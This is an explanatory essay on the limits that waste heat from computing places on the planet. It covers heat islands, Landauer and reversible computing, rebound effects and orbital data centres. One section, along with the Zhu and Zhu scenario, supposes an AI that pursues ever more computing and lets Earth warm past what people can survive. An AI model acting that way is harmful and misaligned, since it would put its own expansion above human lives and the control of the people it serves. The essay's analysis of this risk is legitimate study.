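The surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average after a data centre opened, and the increase at individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The increase was still about 1 °C at 4.5 kilometres, and the researchers detected some warming as far as 10 kilometres away. The widely reported figure of 340 million people affected is the number who live within 10 kilometres of a data centre.

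There are strong reasons to doubt that waste heat caused this warming. Satellites measure the temperature of surfaces, including roofs and asphalt, which can be far hotter than the air on a sunny day. In a blog post criticising the study, Masley assumes that new roofs and paving are 20 °C hotter than the grass they replace. In that case, covering a tenth of a 500-metre satellite cell with them would raise the cell's average temperature by 2 °C, even if the building were empty. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare the sites with new warehouses or shopping centres. That comparison would have shown how much of the warming came from construction.

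The data centres also released too little heat to cause the warming the study found. Masley spreads the output of a 100-megawatt site over a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometres and gets 12.5 watts per square metre. Outdoor surfaces lose at least 10 more watts per square metre for each degree they warm, so this could warm the ground by at most 1.25 °C, even if none of the heat rose or blew away. The study found about 1.5 °C of warming at that distance. Most of its sites were much smaller, at around 10 to 20 megawatts, as Judge (2026) points out in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, written for the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres. On Masley's assumptions, sites of that size could warm the ground by at most 0.25 °C.

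Construction doesn't fully explain the results either. Warming the land by 1 °C out to 4.5 kilometres would take more than 3 square kilometres of new roofs and paving around a typical site, which seems far too much. The temperature also jumps almost as soon as the data centres open. Builders cover land over many months, and operators usually add servers gradually, so neither construction nor server heat should cause a sudden jump. Masley acknowledges having no explanation for it. Until someone explains the jump, the Phoenix measurements are much better evidence of how data centres affect air temperature.

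### Where the heat goes

Waste heat first warms the air or water that cools the machines. Wind then carries the warm air away and mixes it with cooler air. The warm air also rises because it is lighter. On a sunny day, the heat can spread up through a kilometre or more of air. On a calm night, it may stay in the lowest hundred metres or so, which is why waste heat warms cities more after dark.

The warming fades with distance because the same heat spreads through more air. If the stream of air in the earlier calculation widens to a kilometre and deepens to 500 metres, its warming falls from 0.9 °C to less than 0.06 °C, too little to notice. But the stream still carries 100 megawatts of heat, so spreading it out does not reduce the total added to the planet.

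Cooling towers carry heat away by evaporating water. Removing 100 megawatts this way uses about 3,600 tonnes of water a day. The air near the site warms less but becomes more humid, and the vapour releases its heat wherever it condenses. Evaporation does little to protect people from humid heat, because wet-bulb temperature depends on the air's total energy, including the energy stored in its vapour.

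### Ten terawatts in one region

Suppose that computers used 10 TW, about 180 times the average for all data centres in 2025, and occupied 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of South Korea. The heat added to the region would be

10¹³ watts ÷ 10¹¹ square metres = 100 watts per square metre.

Spread over the whole planet, the same heat comes to only 0.02 watts per square metre, which would eventually warm Earth by less than 0.02 °C.

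If the region warmed as much per watt as the median city, 100 watts per square metre would warm it by 1.7 °C. The actual warming would be greater, because wind blows through a city in an hour or two, while air in this region would pass over machines for about 300 kilometres. Li and colleagues describe a theoretical study that gives the extremes. If wind removes heat easily, an area loses 10 to 100 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, so the region would warm by 1 to 10 °C. If wind removes almost no heat, the area loses only about 1.8 watts per square metre for each degree, and the region would warm by more than 50 °C.

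A simple estimate treats the air as a moving layer that picks up heat as it crosses the region:

warming at the downwind edge = Q × L / (1,200 × h × u).

Q is the heat added per square metre, L the distance the air travels over the machines, h the depth of the layer and u the wind speed. If the machines added 100 watts per square metre to a layer 1,000 metres deep, and the air crossed 316 kilometres of them at 5 metres per second, it would be 5.3 °C warmer when it left. The average warming over the region would be about half that. The formula leaves out the heat the air radiates away during the crossing, so it slightly overestimates the warming.

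This much warming would make heatwaves much worse but would probably leave most such regions habitable, whereas several times as much heat would not. Today the most common yearly peak in wet-bulb temperature is 26 to 27 °C, and lightly active young adults start to overheat at 31 °C. Raising the air from that peak to 31 °C takes about 22,000 joules per kilogram. In the same wind, the region's machines would have to use about 40 TW to add that much heat to the air by the time it reached the downwind edge. Reaching 35 °C, close to the survival limit, would take about 90 TW.

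If all the heat from 40 TW entered the air as dry heat, it would also raise the air temperature at the downwind edge by more than 20 °C, which would be deadly in summer almost anywhere. The real warming would be smaller because stronger heating would mix the air more deeply and draw in cooler air from outside, but light winds or power stations inside the region would increase it. The 40 and 90 TW figures are therefore rough, but tens of terawatts, or at most a few hundred, would very likely make a region of this size unlivable for people without cooling.

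A region could therefore become unlivable at around a hundredth of the 7,000 TW that would threaten most of the places where people live. At 40 TW, waste heat would eventually warm the planet by only 0.07 °C. Power use would pass 40 TW about seven years before it reached 7,000 TW if it doubled every year, or about 37 years before if it grew by 15 percent a year. The first ruined region could serve as a warning, but spreading the machines out enough to protect the people nearby would also remove that warning.

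### Land, coast and sea

An inland site puts its heat straight into the air, unless it has a large river or lake for cooling. The safest inland sites for people would be windy, cool and far from towns. A desert has few residents, but its air is already so hot in summer that a few more degrees of dry heat could be deadly.

Sea breezes reduce local heating on coasts. In the simulations by Ichinose and colleagues, a summer daytime breeze of about 5 metres per second from Tokyo Bay kept the business district from developing a hot spot like the one that formed there in winter. By 11 p.m. the air over the land was nearly calm, and a smaller hot spot had appeared around Shinjuku. The sea breeze therefore helps coastal sites least at night, when waste heat warms the air most.

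Coastal machines could also use seawater for cooling. A 100-megawatt data centre that warmed its cooling water by 10 °C would need about 2.4 cubic metres per second, which is easy to pump. The 10 TW in the example would need 240,000 cubic metres per second, more than the flow of the Amazon. Discharging water 10 °C warmer than the sea would kill much of the marine life near the outlets.

Floating sites could spread the heat over a much larger area of water. If 100 watts per square metre went into the top 70 metres of the sea and none escaped, the water would warm by about 0.9 °C a month, while air over land would heat up within hours. The sea surface would then lose most of the extra heat by evaporation, making the wind more humid. People on a downwind coast could face a smaller rise in temperature than people near an inland site, but the humidity could make the heat more dangerous.

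### How much land 7,000 TW would need

The land that machines would occupy equals 7,000 TW divided by the heat that existing sites release per square metre. The campus figure assumes one gigawatt on a site as large as those in Nebraska.

| Heat density | Watts per m² | Land for 7,000 TW | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Phoenix data-centre building | 6,000 | 1.2 million km² | 0.8% |
| A one-gigawatt campus | 275 | 25 million km² | 17% |
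| The regional example | 100 | 70 million km² | 47% |
| Tokyo's 23 wards | 51.5 | 136 million km² | 91% |

The first row covers an area about the size of South Africa, and the second an area slightly larger than North America. Neither area includes land for power stations, which would add their own heat. Solar panels to run the computers would take up practically all the world's land, much more than the computers themselves.

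The machines could not stand side by side over an area the size of South Africa. The Phoenix building can release 6,000 watts per square metre because it is surrounded by cooler air. A building in the middle of a million square kilometres of others like it would have no cooler air nearby, and a surface that had to radiate that much heat would reach about 300 °C. Operators would have to spread the buildings out or pump their heat to the sea, so cooling would limit how closely the machines could be packed long before land ran out.

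## Whether more efficient computers would give off less heat

Operators could pack machines more tightly, and warm the planet less, if each calculation took less energy. But even an efficient chip turns all the power it draws into heat. For all the world's computers together,

total heat = calculations per second × heat per calculation.

Engineers can lower the heat per calculation, but total heat falls only if the number of calculations grows by a smaller factor than efficiency does. Physics limits how low the heat per calculation can go. The number of calculations depends mostly on demand for computing from people or AI systems.

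### The Landauer limit

Some of a computer's heat comes from discarding information. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer pointed out in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) that the inputs to many computing steps can't be worked out from the output. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of adding 2 and 2, where the answer, 4, could also have come from 1 and 3.

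The laws of physics never merge two different states into one. When a chip overwrites the original numbers, the difference between the two cases has to survive somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of atoms, which is heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can release is

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

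In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) report how much energy present hardware uses at several levels.

| Event | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1 |
| One switch that heat rarely disturbs | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 140 |
| One switch of a modern transistor | 3–5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 10,000–17,000 |
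| One multiplication and addition, logic only | 10⁻¹³ to 5 × 10⁻¹² J | 35 million–1.7 billion |
| One operation in a complete AI system | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ J | 3.5–35 billion |

A switch that used only kT ln 2 of energy would be useless for ordinary logic, because heat would keep flipping it at random. The values in the lower rows are so much larger because one operation involves thousands of switches, the wires between them, and the movement of data to and from memory.

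Estimates for complete systems vary. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) calculates how much machine thinking a given power supply could support. The calculation uses 10⁻¹² joules per operation for sustained AI work, a tenth of the lowest figure in the last row. This figure is probably lower partly because operations on shorter numbers take less energy.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a far larger gap, with AI systems using 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times as much energy as the thermodynamic limit for each token (a word or part of one) they write. That limit appears to count only the dozen or two bits in the token itself, but producing a token takes about 10¹² operations, so the figure is a poor guide to how much chips could improve.

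### How far ordinary chips can improve

The energy computers use per operation has fallen from about 100 joules in the 1940s to around a trillionth of a joule, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the improvement is slowing.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much more efficient chips could become with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of them. The estimate combines random values from plausible ranges for each factor that determines the energy of an operation, such as the voltage, the number of transistors that switch and the length of the wires. The central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five in either direction.

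Wires are a large part of the problem. Each time a signal changes, the chip charges a wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed since 2007. Lowering the voltage helps, but below about 0.2 volts the transistors leak so much current that the chip uses more energy. In AI systems, wiring also accounts for most of the energy used to access memory, according to *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026).

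*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the minimum energy for CMOS much higher, at 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, citing Ho and colleagues. But their central estimate is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for an operation on 16-bit numbers, roughly thirty times lower.

The efficiency of graphics chips, which do most AI work, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take 21 years. Sharma's figures suggest that progress on the chips themselves may already be slower. Nvidia's R200, from 2026, draws about twice the power of the B200 it replaces and has a lower peak efficiency when calculating with the shortest numbers. Its advantage comes from moving data with less waste.

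A sudden 200-fold gain in efficiency would delay lethal heating by about 38 years if data centres' power use kept growing by 15 percent a year, and by less than eight years if it doubled annually. Centauri Dreams reports that Laughlin and colleagues calculated a much higher limit, at which computing would be more than ten million times as efficient. That gain would delay lethal heating by about 115 years at 15 percent growth, or 23 years with annual doubling.

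Even these delays are overestimates, because recent growth in power use already includes the benefit of better chips. If efficiency rose by 29 percent a year while power use rose by 15 percent, computing grew by nearly half each year. Once chips stopped improving, power use would grow at that rate too, unless the cost slowed the growth in computing.

### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erased anything would escape the Landauer limit. Landauer considered such a machine but thought it impractical, because records of old steps would soon fill its memory. Bennett (1973) solved this problem in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* by having the machine undo its own work.

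The machine first runs the calculation forward and records each step. It copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the calculation backward, using the record to reverse each step. At the end the record is blank again, and only the input and the answer remain. Clearing random data always releases heat, but the entries in this record are tied to the state of the machine, so the machine can reset them one by one without losing information. Landauer, in *Information is Physical*, later agreed that a computing step has no unavoidable energy requirement.

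Engineers call this reversible computing, and it takes extra time and memory. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) calculated the best compromise for work whose steps must run one after another. Their machine occasionally saves copies of its state, called checkpoints. It can free the memory by undoing the steps that led to a checkpoint or by erasing the checkpoint.

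With room for 12 checkpoints, the machine can advance 1,024 steps for each checkpoint it erases. Bennett's method takes about 59,000 operations to do this, or about 58 for every step forward. Real operations always lose some energy, so erasing more often can use less energy overall. When an erasure used five times as much energy as a reversible operation, avoiding every possible erasure could use more energy than erasing every checkpoint.

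### Slower chips, and more of them

Today's chips lose most of their energy by moving electric charge abruptly. When an ordinary chip charges a component of capacitance C to a voltage V, it loses ½CV² as heat, however good the switch is. Discharging the component then turns the ½CV² stored in it into heat as well.

The chip can lose less by raising the voltage gradually, a technique called adiabatic switching. If the charge, CV, flows over a time t, the current is CV/t. A resistance R turns current² × R × t into heat, so the loss is

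(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

Taking twice as long halves the loss, and the stored energy can flow back into the power supply afterwards.

A circuit can return the charge only if it still has the information needed to undo the step. In *RENESIS*, a paper presenting software for designing these circuits, Thornton (2026) explains that an adiabatic circuit that erases a bit loses the full switching energy, about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic can therefore save energy long before chips get near that limit.

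Suppose an operator has N chips, each doing s calculations a second and losing a × s joules on each one. Total computing is N × s, and total heat is P = a × N × s². Eliminating s gives

total computing = √(N × P / a).

Earley (2020) showed in *Engines of Parsimony* that no design can beat this square-root relationship as a computer grows. Chips fill a volume, but heat can leave only through the surface. The maximum computing rate therefore grows as the square root of surface area × volume for a reversible machine, and only as the surface area for a conventional one.

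Suppose an operator has 100,000 reversible chips that each draw 1,000 watts at full speed, for a total of 100 megawatts. If the operator expanded to ten million chips and ran each at a tenth of full speed, each would draw a hundredth of the power, or 10 watts. The total would still be 100 megawatts, but the chips would do ten times as much computing. For the original amount of computing, the operator could run each chip at a hundredth of full speed. Each would then draw 0.1 watts, and the total heat would fall to 1 megawatt.

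An operator with plenty of material but limited cooling would do best to keep adding slow reversible chips. This wouldn't reduce the heat if the operator always wanted more computing, because running at the cooling limit would still provide more computing than running below it. But extra heat would add less computing than it does with conventional chips. Doubling the heat limit doubles the computing conventional chips can do, while a fixed number of reversible chips can do only 41 percent more.

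The same relationship means that reversible chips would lose less computing than conventional ones when power is cut. Reducing a system from 7,000 to 70 TW would lose 99 percent of the computing with conventional chips and 90 percent with reversible ones. If the operator also used a hundred times as many reversible chips, no computing would be lost.

Leakage limits how far this can go. Chips leak a little current for as long as they are on, so a slower chip leaks more energy per calculation. If each chip in the example leaked 10 watts, 1 percent of its full power, the ten million chips at a hundredth of full speed would release 101 megawatts instead of 1. Slow chips also suit only work that can run in parallel because, as Thumann and Soloveichik point out, extra chips cannot speed up steps that must wait for one another.

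### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s, but they did not save energy in practice. The most prominent recent effort is by Vaire, a London company that Earley co-founded. In May 2025, Fortune reported the company's claim that its first components could halve the electricity needed for many computations (Kahn, 2025).

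In August 2025 Vaire tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30 percent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The chip combined reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that raises and lowers the voltage gradually. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple and would aim for competitive performance with a second.

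A saving of 30 percent shows that the method works, but it is small. Ordinary graphics chips usually improve by as much in about 17 months. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early chips as proof of concept rather than commercial products. Vaire expects all computing to be reversible in 15 years, which would require far larger savings on far more complex chips.

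Most adiabatic circuits carry every signal on two complementary wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices. They also need several carefully timed power signals, and the circuit that generates those signals loses energy, which could cancel the saving. Thornton found few automated tools for designing such chips and expects them to suit highly repetitive calculations better than general-purpose processors.

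Other hardware might eventually give off less heat. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes storing bits in the spins of single electrons at 4 kelvins. With the losses assumed for an existing device, one logic operation would release about 100 times the Landauer limit at that temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would release 75 joules into a room for every joule it removed from the chip.

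Errors prevent any of these machines from running without giving off heat. Bennett calculated that in an imaginary computer made of colliding, frictionless balls, tiny changes in gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. A machine can correct such errors, but Earley explains that it then has to discard the information about what went wrong, which releases heat.

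This minimum is low if errors are rare. With one error in a million operations, a machine would have to discard only about 0.00002 bits per operation. But running more slowly gives disturbances longer to act during each step, so errors also limit how slowly a useful machine can run.

### The rebound effect

James Watt's steam engine used less coal for the same work. That made steam power worth using for many more jobs, and Britain burned more coal. Economists call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to raise total energy use.

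Whether greater efficiency reduces total energy use depends on how strongly demand for computing responds to its cost. Suppose energy is the only cost of computing, and each 1 percent fall in cost raises demand by ε percent. Total energy use is then proportional to e^(1−ε), where e is the energy per calculation. If e halves, energy use falls by 29 percent when ε is 0.5 but rises by 41 percent when ε is 1.5.

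*Photons = Tokens* reports that AI is in the second situation. As tokens became cheaper, companies started using AI for work that had been too expensive before, such as processing documents in bulk, translating speech as people talk and writing code continuously. Each tenfold fall in cost expanded the market more than tenfold. Consistent with this, data centres' electricity use rose 17 percent in 2025, while efficiency was improving rapidly. That doesn't prove efficiency caused the rise, because AI systems also became more capable, which would have increased demand even at a constant price.

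Energy savings alone would probably cause a weaker rebound, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Halving its energy use would therefore lower the cost of computing by less than 5 percent. Demand would double in response only if ε were about 15, which is implausible.

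Electricity supply can limit computing even when electricity is cheap. Data-centre companies are short of grid connections, and a company with a 100-megawatt connection will normally use all of it. If its chips become twice as efficient, it can do twice as much computing and release the same heat. As long as these shortages last and customers want the extra computing, better chips will save very little power.

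Over longer periods, AI could also increase demand by making the whole economy grow. Nachtrieb and Smith cite work by Turliuk and Sterman that describes several such feedbacks, including rebound. Their own simulation leaves these feedbacks out and assumes a fixed growth rate.

Demand for computation would level off if people were the only users. Suppose eight billion people did nothing but read AI-written text, at five tokens a second. *Photons = Tokens* puts the energy used per token at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, so generating that text would take 0.014 to 0.3 TW. Video and other uses would add to this, but human attention is limited, and more efficient chips would lower the total.

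Sharma equates a human brain with about 10¹⁶ operations a second, give or take a factor of ten. On that basis, 7,000 TW of computing at today's efficiency would equal about 700 billion brains, or 85 for every person alive. It is hard to see why people would want so much computing. A commenter on Centauri Dreams compared such projections to those of a 19th-century economist planning for ever-growing demand for horseshoes. However, what people want does not limit demand from AI systems that work for other AI systems.

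If computing served only human needs, demand for it could therefore stop growing while its waste heat was still far below the lethal range. Demand would be much less likely to stop growing if AI systems could pay for their own computing and always had a use for more.

### Savings in the rest of the economy

AI might also reduce heat by making other industries less wasteful. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, the paper that preceded their 6.5-year warning, argue that it would first cut the world's energy use and then multiply it. They write total energy use as

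present use − savings from AI + AI's own use.

Their main example is shipping. They estimate that planning the best routes for the world's 40,000 largest ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel, or about 10,000 joules of fuel for each joule of computing. They expect these savings to exceed AI's energy use at first. They expect that later, AI systems no longer slowed by humans will use the savings to expand production and computing until the heat from both exceeds what Earth can withstand.

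The general pattern is plausible, because savings can never exceed the 20 TW that people use now, while AI's own use has no such limit. But Zhu and Zhu assume the turning points instead of measuring them. They suggest that energy use might start to climb when AI manages three times as much production as humans do today, and might pass Earth's limit at ten times. They also consider a case in which each joule of computing eliminates ten joules of waste elsewhere, but give no evidence that this ratio would hold across the economy. Finally, they assume that AI systems would want to use the saved energy themselves.

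The second turning point looks much too early. At today's energy use per unit of output, ten times today's production would release about 200 TW of heat and warm the planet by 0.3 °C. To release 7,000 TW at that level of production, AI-run industry would have to use 35 times as much energy per unit of output as the present economy.

Zhu and Zhu recommend using the savings from greater efficiency for more AI while keeping total heat at or below its present level. This would work however strong the rebound was, because it limits total heat directly.

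Heavy industry has much less room to improve than computing. Separating iron from the oxygen in its ore takes at least 7 megajoules per kilogram, and steelmakers now use around 20. For aluminium the minimum is about 30, and smelters use around 50. Even perfect plants would cut energy use by a factor of two or three at most. The metal stores that minimum energy and releases it as heat when it corrodes.

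Mining also requires a minimum amount of energy. Lifting a tonne of rock 500 metres takes 5 megajoules, and ore that contains 0.5 percent copper yields one tonne of metal per 200 tonnes of rock. Lifting enough ore for a tonne of copper therefore takes about a gigajoule, before any crushing or smelting.

Transport has a minimum energy use only at a given speed. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, so a vehicle that travels half as fast loses a quarter as much energy to it per kilometre. Moving goods at the same rate then takes twice as many vehicles, and more metal to build them.

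## Whether an AI seeking more computing power would run Earth hot

Over the long run, machines on a planet can release only as much heat as the planet can lose to space, and a hotter surface loses more. An AI that wanted as much computing as possible might therefore let Earth warm up, even if it had no wish to harm people. How much it would gain depends on its computers and power stations, the water in the air, and whether it could build in space instead.

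### Why a hotter surface allows more computing

A bare surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre. At the Landauer limit, erasing one bit releases kT ln 2 joules. Each square metre of ideal computers could therefore erase

σT⁴ ÷ (kT ln 2) = σT³ ÷ (k ln 2)

bits per second, so computing per square metre rises with the cube of temperature.

At 288 kelvins, today's average, a bare surface sheds 390 watts per square metre, which allows 1.4 × 10²³ bit erasures a second. At 373 kelvins, the boiling point of water, it sheds about 1,100 watts, which allows 3.1 × 10²³. The hotter surface sheds 2.8 times as much heat but allows only 2.2 times as much computing, because each erasure releases more heat at the higher temperature.

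Computing on today's chips would rise about 2.8-fold, in proportion to the heat, because the energy each switch uses depends mostly on voltage and wiring. A fixed number of reversible chips would gain only about 1.7-fold, because their computing grows with the square root of power.

Running hot helps only if surface area limits computing. If energy is the limit, cold computers are better, because a joule can erase 30 percent more bits at 288 kelvins than at 373. An AI short of fuel would keep its machines cold, but one with plentiful fusion power and only one planet might let them run hot.

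The comparison also leaves out sunlight, which already accounts for practically all the heat Earth can shed at its present temperature. Each degree of warming would let machines release about another 600 TW indefinitely, so an AI that accepted 12 °C of warming could release about 7,000 TW. That is nearly twelve times what it could release at 1 °C, while the Landauer limit would be only 4 percent higher. The incentive to warm Earth is therefore much stronger at first than the cube rule suggests.

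### What high temperatures cost

Power stations are less efficient in hot surroundings. A nuclear or fossil-fuel plant makes electricity by letting heat flow from something hot to something cooler, and it can convert at most a fraction 1 − T/T_hot of that heat, where T_hot is the temperature of the heat source and T is the temperature of the surroundings. If T_hot is 600 kelvins, about as hot as the water in most of today's reactors, the maximum is 52 percent in surroundings at 288 kelvins and 38 percent at 373 kelvins.

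The heat that a plant fails to convert also has to leave the planet, so computing per square metre becomes proportional to

T³ × (1 − T/T_hot).

With a power plant running at a T_hot of 600 kelvins, warming the surface from 288 to 373 kelvins increases computing 1.6-fold instead of 2.2-fold. Computing peaks when the surface reaches three quarters of T_hot, or 450 kelvins (177 °C), where the gain is 1.8-fold, and any further warming reduces it. If the plant ran at 1,000 kelvins, the gain at a surface temperature of 373 kelvins would be 1.9-fold. Silicon solar panels typically lose about 0.35 percent of their output per degree, so 85 °C of warming would reduce their output by about 30 percent.

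Today's chips could not run in such heat without refrigeration. They slow down at 83 to 85 °C, and liquid coolant has to be 15 to 25 °C cooler than the chip, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). So the coolant can be no hotter than about 40 to 60 °C. Pumping heat from coolant at 50 °C into surroundings at 100 °C would take at least 0.15 watts of power for every watt of heat the chips release, and real heat pumps would need at least twice that.

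Running the chips hotter would wear them out faster. By a common rule of thumb, failure rates double with every 10 °C rise in temperature. Forethought estimates from a Meta cluster of 16,384 Nvidia chips that about 9 percent fail each year. If they ran 30 °C hotter, the rule implies that about half would fail within a year. Silicon carbide circuits can work at several hundred degrees, but they are far simpler than modern processors. An advanced AI might improve them enough to remove this obstacle.

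Water vapour sets a harder limit. Once waste heat passed the threshold for a runaway greenhouse, the cube rule would no longer apply. The planet's heat loss to space would stop rising as the ground warmed, while each bit erased at the Landauer limit would release more heat. The ground would keep warming until the heat destroyed the machines.

An AI with long-term uses for Earth would therefore have a reason to stop short of boiling the oceans, though it might still warm the planet well past what people can survive. Boiling the oceans would make sense only if the AI expected to finish with Earth before the heat ruined its equipment.

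### Shedding more heat without warming the ground

An AI could also offset some of its waste heat by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Doubling the concentration traps about 2,000 TW, so halving it would let machines release roughly that much heat without warming Earth. Each further halving would allow about the same amount again. But most of the greenhouse effect comes from water vapour and clouds, which the oceans would keep replenishing.

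Shading the planet would offset much more heat. Blocking 5.7 percent of sunlight would offset 7,000 TW of waste heat, and blocking all of it would offset 122,000 TW. The smaller shade would cover 7.3 million square kilometres, slightly less than Australia. At 10 grams per square metre, it would weigh 73 million tonnes and require nearly 500,000 launches of 150 tonnes each. Launching it into orbit would cost about $1 trillion at $13 per kilogram, which Forethought considers close to the lowest possible price. Placing it between Earth and the Sun, 1.5 million kilometres away, would cost more.

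Radiators above most of the water vapour could send heat straight to space. On Forethought's figures for panels in orbit, shedding 7,000 TW would take about 11 million square kilometres of radiators at 20 °C, an area larger than Canada, or 2.2 million at 150 °C. Pipes would have to carry the heat up at least 10 kilometres, so putting the computers in space would probably be easier.

Waste heat is therefore a firm limit only for an economy that can't build much in space. If an AI could launch heavy loads cheaply, it could release 7,000 TW on Earth without warming the planet, or release the heat elsewhere.

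### Radiators in a vacuum

Space is a poor coolant, despite being cold, because it has no air or water to carry heat away. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, said "It's really hard to get the heat off" at an event reported in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). Zhu and Zhu expect clusters that release gigawatts of heat to need radiators spanning several square kilometres.

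Forethought agrees about the size but finds the problem manageable. It considers a flat white panel that radiates from both sides while absorbing a little sunlight and some heat from Earth:

net heat shed = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF × (0.3S + σT_Earth⁴).

Here ε (0.92) is the fraction of an ideal radiator's infrared that the panel emits, and α (0.09) is the fraction of sunlight it absorbs. S is the strength of sunlight, F (about a quarter) is the share of the panel's view that Earth fills, and T_Earth is 253 kelvins. At 20 °C the panel emits 770 watts per square metre and absorbs 137, so it sheds a net 633. The net figure rises to 866 at 40 °C and nearly 1,500 at 80 °C.

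The formula makes a small error in assuming that the panel absorbs only 9 percent of Earth's infrared, because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Using 92 percent lowers the result at 20 °C to between about 530 and 585 watts, depending on whether one or both sides face Earth. But the formula also assumes that one side faces the Sun directly, and turning the panel edge-on would recover the loss, so Forethought's conclusion stands.

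In space, a gigawatt of computing at 40 °C would need 1.2 square kilometres of radiator panels. Forethought estimates that these would weigh 2.4 kilograms per square metre including pumps and pipes, or about 2,800 tonnes in total. The solar panels would weigh three to six times as much, at 8,400 to 17,600 tonnes. Nobody has flown radiators as light as these on such a scale. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, compared with roughly 360 in this design.

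Engineers may be able to save weight by combining the parts. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite with its chips and radiators spread over the same area as its solar panels. Heat would then travel only a short distance from each chip to the surface that radiates it.

### Launch costs and orbital data centres in 2026

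Companies want to put computers in orbit for the solar power. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel is almost always in sunlight and produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. It needs few batteries and no connection to the grid. But Forethought says launching it costs about $1,500 per kilogram today.

The price will depend mainly on Starship, the large rocket SpaceX is developing. Forethought estimates $475 per kilogram if SpaceX uses each rocket once, $93 if it uses both stages ten times, and $51 if it uses both 25 times. By early 2026 Starship had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had reused a booster but not an upper stage.

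The table gives Forethought's estimates for a gigawatt of computing over five years. Each includes $25.6 billion for the computing hardware.

| Site | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Solar power with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Earth | Electricity from the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth | Off-grid power with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Space | Launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
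| Space | Launch at $100, with somewhat lighter equipment | $35.0 billion |
| Space | Launch at $50, with much lighter equipment | $30.3 billion |

Repairs are a large uncertainty. Technicians can replace dead chips on Earth but not in orbit, where a dead chip wastes the power and cooling built for it. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, a satellite would lose 38 percent of its chips in five years. Forethought includes this loss, but a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* thought it generous to assume that chips would fail no faster in space than on the ground.

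Other analyses are more sceptical about cost. BCG, a consulting firm, estimates that orbital data centres would today cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on Earth. It thinks they could be technically feasible at scale in five to ten years but are unlikely to compete on price. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) finds that they could replace ordinary data centres for users on Earth only if they were light, long-lived, heavily used, and cheap to build, launch and communicate with. Its figures imply a mass of about 40 kilograms per kilowatt, and Forethought's launch forecast implies almost the same.

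Companies are going ahead with orbital data centres anyway. SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Google plans clusters of satellites carrying its own AI chips. The start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025, and a Chinese project has run an AI model on some of its 12 satellites. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

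Opposition to data centres on the ground may help plans to put them in orbit. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, describes the satellite industry's interest in space computing after voters turned against new sites, though some of the proposed uses are small, such as analysing satellite images on board. Orbital data centres could meet opposition too. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* warned that people would see them from their backyards.

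Forethought expects little of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030, but thinks much or even most of the capacity added in the 2030s could be. Its slow scenario has 4 gigawatts in orbit in 2031, and its fast one has up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. These forecasts assume that AI does not transform the economy first. Even 100 gigawatts (0.1 TW) is one 70,000th of the low end of the lethal power range.

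### When heat favours space over Earth

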